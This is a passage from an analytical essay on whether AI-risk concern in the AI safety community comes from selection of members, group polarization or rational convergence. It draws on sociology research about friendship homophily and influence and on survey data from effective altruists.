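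Selection therefore accounts for 6 of the 9 points. The other 3 could come from group polarization or rational convergence. If people outside the group who also started at about 22.5% rose by 3 points over the same period, the members' change could have happened without discussion inside the group. If the outsiders rose by only 1 point, something about membership would have to explain the other 2, such as discussion or evidence that only members had seen.

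The outsiders need to start from estimates similar to the members'. Evidence that moves someone from 22.5% to 25.5% multiplies her odds by about 1.18, and the same evidence would move someone at 5% only to about 5.8%. Someone who compared members with typical AI researchers in percentage points would find that the members rose by 3 points and the researchers by 0.8, and might wrongly attribute the difference to discussion.

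The result also depends on the order of events. If the 40 newcomers arrive before the other 80 change their minds, their arrival raises the average from 22.5% to 27%. When the 80 then raise their estimates by 3 points each, the average rises by only 2 points, to 29%, because they are now two-thirds of the group. Entry now accounts for 4.5 points and within-person change for 2, although every individual has the same estimates as before. Researchers who publish such a breakdown should therefore also give the average change per continuing member, which is 3 points in both cases.

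### School friends who smoke and drink alike

Sociologists have studied a similar problem among teenagers. Teenagers who smoke tend to have friends who smoke, either because smokers choose one another as friends or because friends influence each other to start.

In 1978 Denise Kandel published one of the first studies to follow friendships over time. The textbook chapter *Homophily* (the tendency of similar people to form ties) describes how she asked high-school students, at the beginning and end of a school year, to name their best friend and report their own marijuana use, misbehaviour, educational plans and political views. Friends who differed widely in marijuana use, misbehaviour and educational plans were more likely to drift apart, and students' new best friends resembled them more than the old ones had. Political views were less useful for predicting which friendships would form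 or end. An estimate of AI risk is probably more like a political view than a marijuana habit, so people may not choose friends by their estimates even though they choose them by their habits.

Kandel measured influence in pairs who stayed friends and selection among pupils who changed friends. Steglich, Snijders and Pearson (2010), in *Dynamic Networks and Behavior*, object that this misses changes between surveys. Suppose two pupils are strangers and neither drinks. One starts drinking out of loneliness, and the other befriends him and helps him stop. If all this happens between two surveys, the data show only two non-drinkers who became friends, which looks like selection. Steglich and his colleagues calculate that, in their own data, including changes that cancelled out between surveys would add 7–10% to the changes they observed.

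Researchers followed 160 pupils at a Glasgow school through three yearly surveys, starting at age 12 or 13. Pupils named up to six friends and reported how much they smoked and drank. The researchers built a statistical model in which pupils change one friendship or one habit at a time between surveys. Running the model with selection or influence switched off showed how much of the similarity between friends depended on each.

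The table gives the shares implied by their simulations. Moran's I and Geary's c are two standard measures of how alike connected people are. The ranges arise because the effect of adding a process to the model differs slightly from the effect of removing it.

| Habit and measure | Selection | Influence | Other processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, Moran's I | 25% | 37–38% | 37% |
| Smoking, Geary's c | 34–36% | 20–22% | 44% |
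| Alcohol, Moran's I | 28–33% | 46–51% | 21% |
| Alcohol, Geary's c | 37–39% | 41–43% | 20% |

Influence was larger than selection for alcohol on both measures, but for smoking, which was larger depended on the measure. Moran's I gives more weight to people far from the average, so Steglich and colleagues conclude that influence was stronger among pupils with extreme habits. A study of AI risk would face a similar choice between percentage points and odds. Whether community leaders or AI researchers have the more varied estimates already depends on which of these is used.

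The other processes included similarity that existed before the study and friendships that formed for unrelated reasons, such as having a friend in common. In a simpler model that ignored most of these processes, pupils clearly seemed to choose friends whose smoking and drinking matched their own. In the full model, the evidence for this fell just short of statistical significance. *Selection and Influence Mechanisms Associated With Marijuana Initiation and Use* (de la Haye, Green and colleagues, 2013), a larger study of 1,612 students in two high schools, did find evidence of such selection for marijuana use. Two worried AI researchers may also be friends for an unrelated reason, such as sharing an office, rather than because either looked for a worried friend.

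### Why following friendships may not be enough

Even years of records can mislead if an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they later believe. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him. They may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met through a shared love of roller coasters that reflects an unmeasured taste for thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safest. In the dispute about AI risk, Joey's example corresponds to group polarization, the shared tastes to selection, and the collapsing bridge to rational convergence.

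The unmeasured taste for thrills is the hardest to deal with. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his own taste for thrills and, because friends tend to be alike, of Ian's. It therefore helps to predict what Ian will do next, even if Joey has no influence on him.

The same thing could happen with risk estimates. Suppose Nora and Omar become friends because both enjoy long theoretical arguments, and everyone with that taste raises their estimate from 10% to 30% in their second year of reading about AI. Nora started reading in 2022 and Omar in 2023, so her estimate rises a year before his. Omar would appear in the records to be following his friend, but he would have reached 30% without ever meeting her.

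Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unmeasured trait affects both people's friendships and their behaviour, different mixtures of selection and influence can produce exactly the same data. A larger survey of the same kind wouldn't help, so researchers have to measure the trait or make strong assumptions about how it works. Steglich and colleagues assume that their Glasgow study measured everything relevant, but they accept that an unmeasured trait could imitate either process. The trait's effect looks like influence if people who share it become friends before they change their behaviour, and like selection if they change first.

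*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes how people with social ties also tend to experience the same events, which can change them in the same way. Two safety researchers who are friends at the same company might both become more worried after seeing the same confidential test results. Someone who knew only about their friendship and their risk estimates could mistake this rational convergence for social influence.

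Influence can also make a trait seem to affect people's opinions when it doesn't. In a simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people belonged to one of two types and mostly had friends of their own type. Each began with one of two opinions at random and then usually copied a randomly chosen friend. After a while, a person's type predicted their opinion, although type had no effect on opinions, and in one run the relationship later reversed. If philosophers in the AI safety community gave higher estimates than engineers, the difference could likewise arise because philosophers mostly talk to philosophers and engineers to engineers, rather than because of their training.

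The best way to separate selection from group influence is to assign people to discussion groups at random. An introductory course could do this and record students' estimates of AI risk before and after. If students placed with more worried members became more worried than the rest, hidden preferences couldn't explain the difference, because the students hadn't chosen their groups. The course could also give some students the readings without the discussion. That would show how much discussion changed the estimates, but not whether it did so through good arguments or social pressure.

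Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can compare the people who may have influenced someone with people who are just as similar to her but had no influence on her. Shalizi and Thomas mention a study that used this approach. For AI risk, researchers could compare a new employee's later estimates with those of her colleagues and with those of people who accepted a job at the same organisation but withdrew before starting. The people who withdrew resemble her colleagues but never talked to her. If her estimates followed her colleagues' much more closely, the difference would probably come from working together, though some of it could come from evidence that her colleagues showed her.

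### People who change their minds before joining

The group's average rose from 20% to 29%, and entry contributed 3.5 points of that rise. This contribution counts as selection because the 40 newcomers were already at 36% when they joined. But suppose they had averaged 15% before they first read the community's forums. If they had joined then, they would have lowered the average from 25.5% to 22%. The forums' arguments would therefore have changed the effect of entry from a 3.5-point fall to a 3.5-point rise, even though the records contain no newcomer who changed their mind after joining.

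Selection still mattered, because it determined which of the readers persuaded by the posts became members. Many of the 40 might never have joined if they had still been at 15%, and thousands of other people may have read the same posts, remained unconvinced and gone elsewhere.

The answer also depends on which group the researcher is studying. Many AI safety researchers come from effective altruism. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they had changed the cause they prioritised since joining the movement. Among those who would choose the long-term future and catastrophic risks if they had to pick one broad cause, 55% said they had changed. Someone might join effective altruism to fight poverty, become worried about AI there and then take a job in AI safety. She counts as a case of within-person change in a study of effective altruism,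 but as a case of selection in a study of AI safety organisations.

Researchers could avoid this confusion by recording each person's estimate of AI risk when they first encounter the subject, when they join the group and several times during membership. The first estimate is the hardest to get, because nobody knows in advance which readers of an article about AI risk will still care about it five years later. Asking members to recall their first estimate is a poor substitute, since people misremember their earlier opinions. Old forum comments, blog posts and prediction records might help, though they cover only people who wrote their views down.

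### Persuasion that leads to exit

Departures can hide persuasion too. Suppose 100 members all estimate the risk at 25%. Twenty of them read a sceptical essay, lower their estimates to 5% and leave. The remaining 80 still average 25%, so a researcher who follows only current members will wrongly conclude that the essay persuaded nobody.

A survey taken after the essay but before the departures would find an average of 21%. The researcher would then see persuasion lower the average by 4 points and exit raise it by 4. Without that survey, the average would appear unchanged. Every good counterargument could persuade some members, and the community would still look stubborn because those members had left.

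How to interpret these departures depends heavily on when the leavers acquired their low estimates. If the twenty had always been at 5%, their departure would be simple selection. If their estimates fell from 25% to 5% while they were members, they are evidence that members can change their minds in response to arguments for lower risk, which somewhat favours rational convergence. A survey of leavers should therefore ask what they believed when they joined as well as when they left.

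### How selection changes the argument pool

The decomposition counts exit, within-person change and entry separately, but each can change the size of the others. To see how this happens under persuasive-arguments theory, suppose ten people start at odds of 1:9 for AI catastrophe. Five of them each know a different argument for danger that doubles the odds, and the other five each know a different argument against it that halves them. Before anyone talks, the first five put the probability of catastrophe at about 18% and the others at about 5%, for an average of about 12%.

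If all ten share what they know, the arguments cancel out and everyone ends at 10%. If three of the sceptics leave and nobody talks, the average of the remaining seven is about 14%. If the three sceptics leave first and the other seven then share what they know, they have five arguments for danger and two against, so their odds become 8:9, or about 47%. Discussion alone lowers the average by nearly 2 points and exit alone raises it by nearly 3, but exit followed by discussion raises it by 35.

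Nearly all of those 35 points required both selection and discussion, so it makes little sense to divide them between the two. Everyone in the room may also have been honest and careful with the arguments they heard. Their mistake was to treat seven people's arguments as a fair sample after three people with opposing arguments had left.

The loop can then continue. A newcomer who visits a group at 47% may find it absurd and leave, so the group loses another argument against, while a worried visitor stays and adds one in favour. Social networks can make this worse by limiting whom people meet. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) found that very similar pairs at a large university were more likely than average to form new ties, but that people mostly formed ties through mutual friends and shared activities. In the AI safety community, a newcomer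 with no preference for worried friends may still end up with them, because the first people she meets introduce her to the people they know.

Such a loop has limits, because members can read the departed sceptics' essays, and an argument that everyone has already heard loses its effect. One test for a loop is the order of events. If sceptics' departures repeatedly come before a shift in the forum's arguments, and that shift comes before a rise in continuing members' estimates, selection is probably feeding polarization. Bringing the missing arguments back would be a stronger test. In the example, if the three sceptics returned and gave their arguments, everyone's estimate should fall from 47% to 10%.

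### What the AI risk data show so far

Most of the existing data concern patterns that all three explanations predict. In surveys, members worry more than outsiders, and experts who know the safety literature tend to be more concerned than those who don't. The spread of members' estimates has not visibly narrowed. Leaders' answers in 2026 were nearly as far apart as safety researchers' answers in 2021, though the two surveys asked different questions.

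The best evidence about newcomers comes from the Harvard audience, whose high estimates before the talk suggest selection. The 2019 survey of effective altruists suggests persuasion after joining that movement. Both explanations could be right if people become worried about AI while in effective altruism or on the forums, before they take up AI safety.

The closest evidence on change over years of membership comes from 184 people who answered surveys of effective altruists in both 2015 and 2017. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) reports that 19.6% of them raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 3.8% moved it out of that range. That is 36 people against 7, a split that chance alone would almost never produce. The shift in first priorities was weaker. 24 people made AI their first priority and 13 replaced it with something else, a difference that could easily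 be due to chance.

These figures are good evidence of within-person change, but either discussion or AI's progress in those two years could have caused it. They also measure priorities rather than probabilities, and a person might move AI up her list because she found a promising way to reduce the risk, without thinking the risk had grown. Anyone who lost interest and stopped answering the survey is missing from the 184.

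Hurford and Barnett also found that people who had known about effective altruism since 2013 or earlier gave AI a higher priority than later arrivals did. People may become more concerned about AI over time, or the earlier recruits may have been more concerned from the start. The same surveys' data on global poverty show why it is risky to infer individual change from such comparisons. Newcomers favoured work on global poverty less than veterans did in 2015 but more in 2017, apparently because different kinds of people were joining. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* describes a 2024 round of the surveys with about 1,850 respondents. If enough of them also answered the earlier rounds, researchers could follow individuals for much longer than two years.

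The community's average shows no obvious rise, since the leaders' median in 2026 lay between the two medians from 2021. This counts against a steady upward drift caused by members trying to outdo one another, but the 2026 question was worded more strictly, which could hide a real rise.

Researchers would need a separate survey of people who leave. The raw forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may already allow a small version of this test, because they could show whether the experts who dropped out were initially more or less worried than those who stayed.

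The evidence on arguments against peers' positions is mixed. The AI Impacts poll suggests that counterarguments matter, but forecasters in the 2023 debate expected their peers' changes of mind to sway them too. An experiment could show members a low estimate with no reasons and attribute it at random to a close colleague or to an equally qualified stranger. If members changed their own estimates much more when the estimate was attributed to the colleague, loyalty would be a likely explanation, although they might also know more about the colleague's judgment.

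A few people have revised their views in response to good news, including three concerned forecasters in the 2023 debate and, on timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo. Rational convergence predicts such revisions, but people who explain them to researchers or announce them publicly may be unusually willing to change their minds. These cases also don't show whether the people involved moved as far as comparable outsiders would have.

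Outsiders have responded in different ways. AI researchers' median doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which fits the idea that visible progress in AI also persuades people outside the community, although the surveys did not follow the same individuals. The sceptical forecasters barely changed their views during the 2023 debate.

Personal accounts describe pressure both to raise and to lower the risk estimates people give in public, so it is unclear whether public estimates would be higher or lower than private ones, if they differ. Higher public estimates would point to social comparison, but the Colorado experiment showed that a match between public and private estimates wouldn't rule it out.
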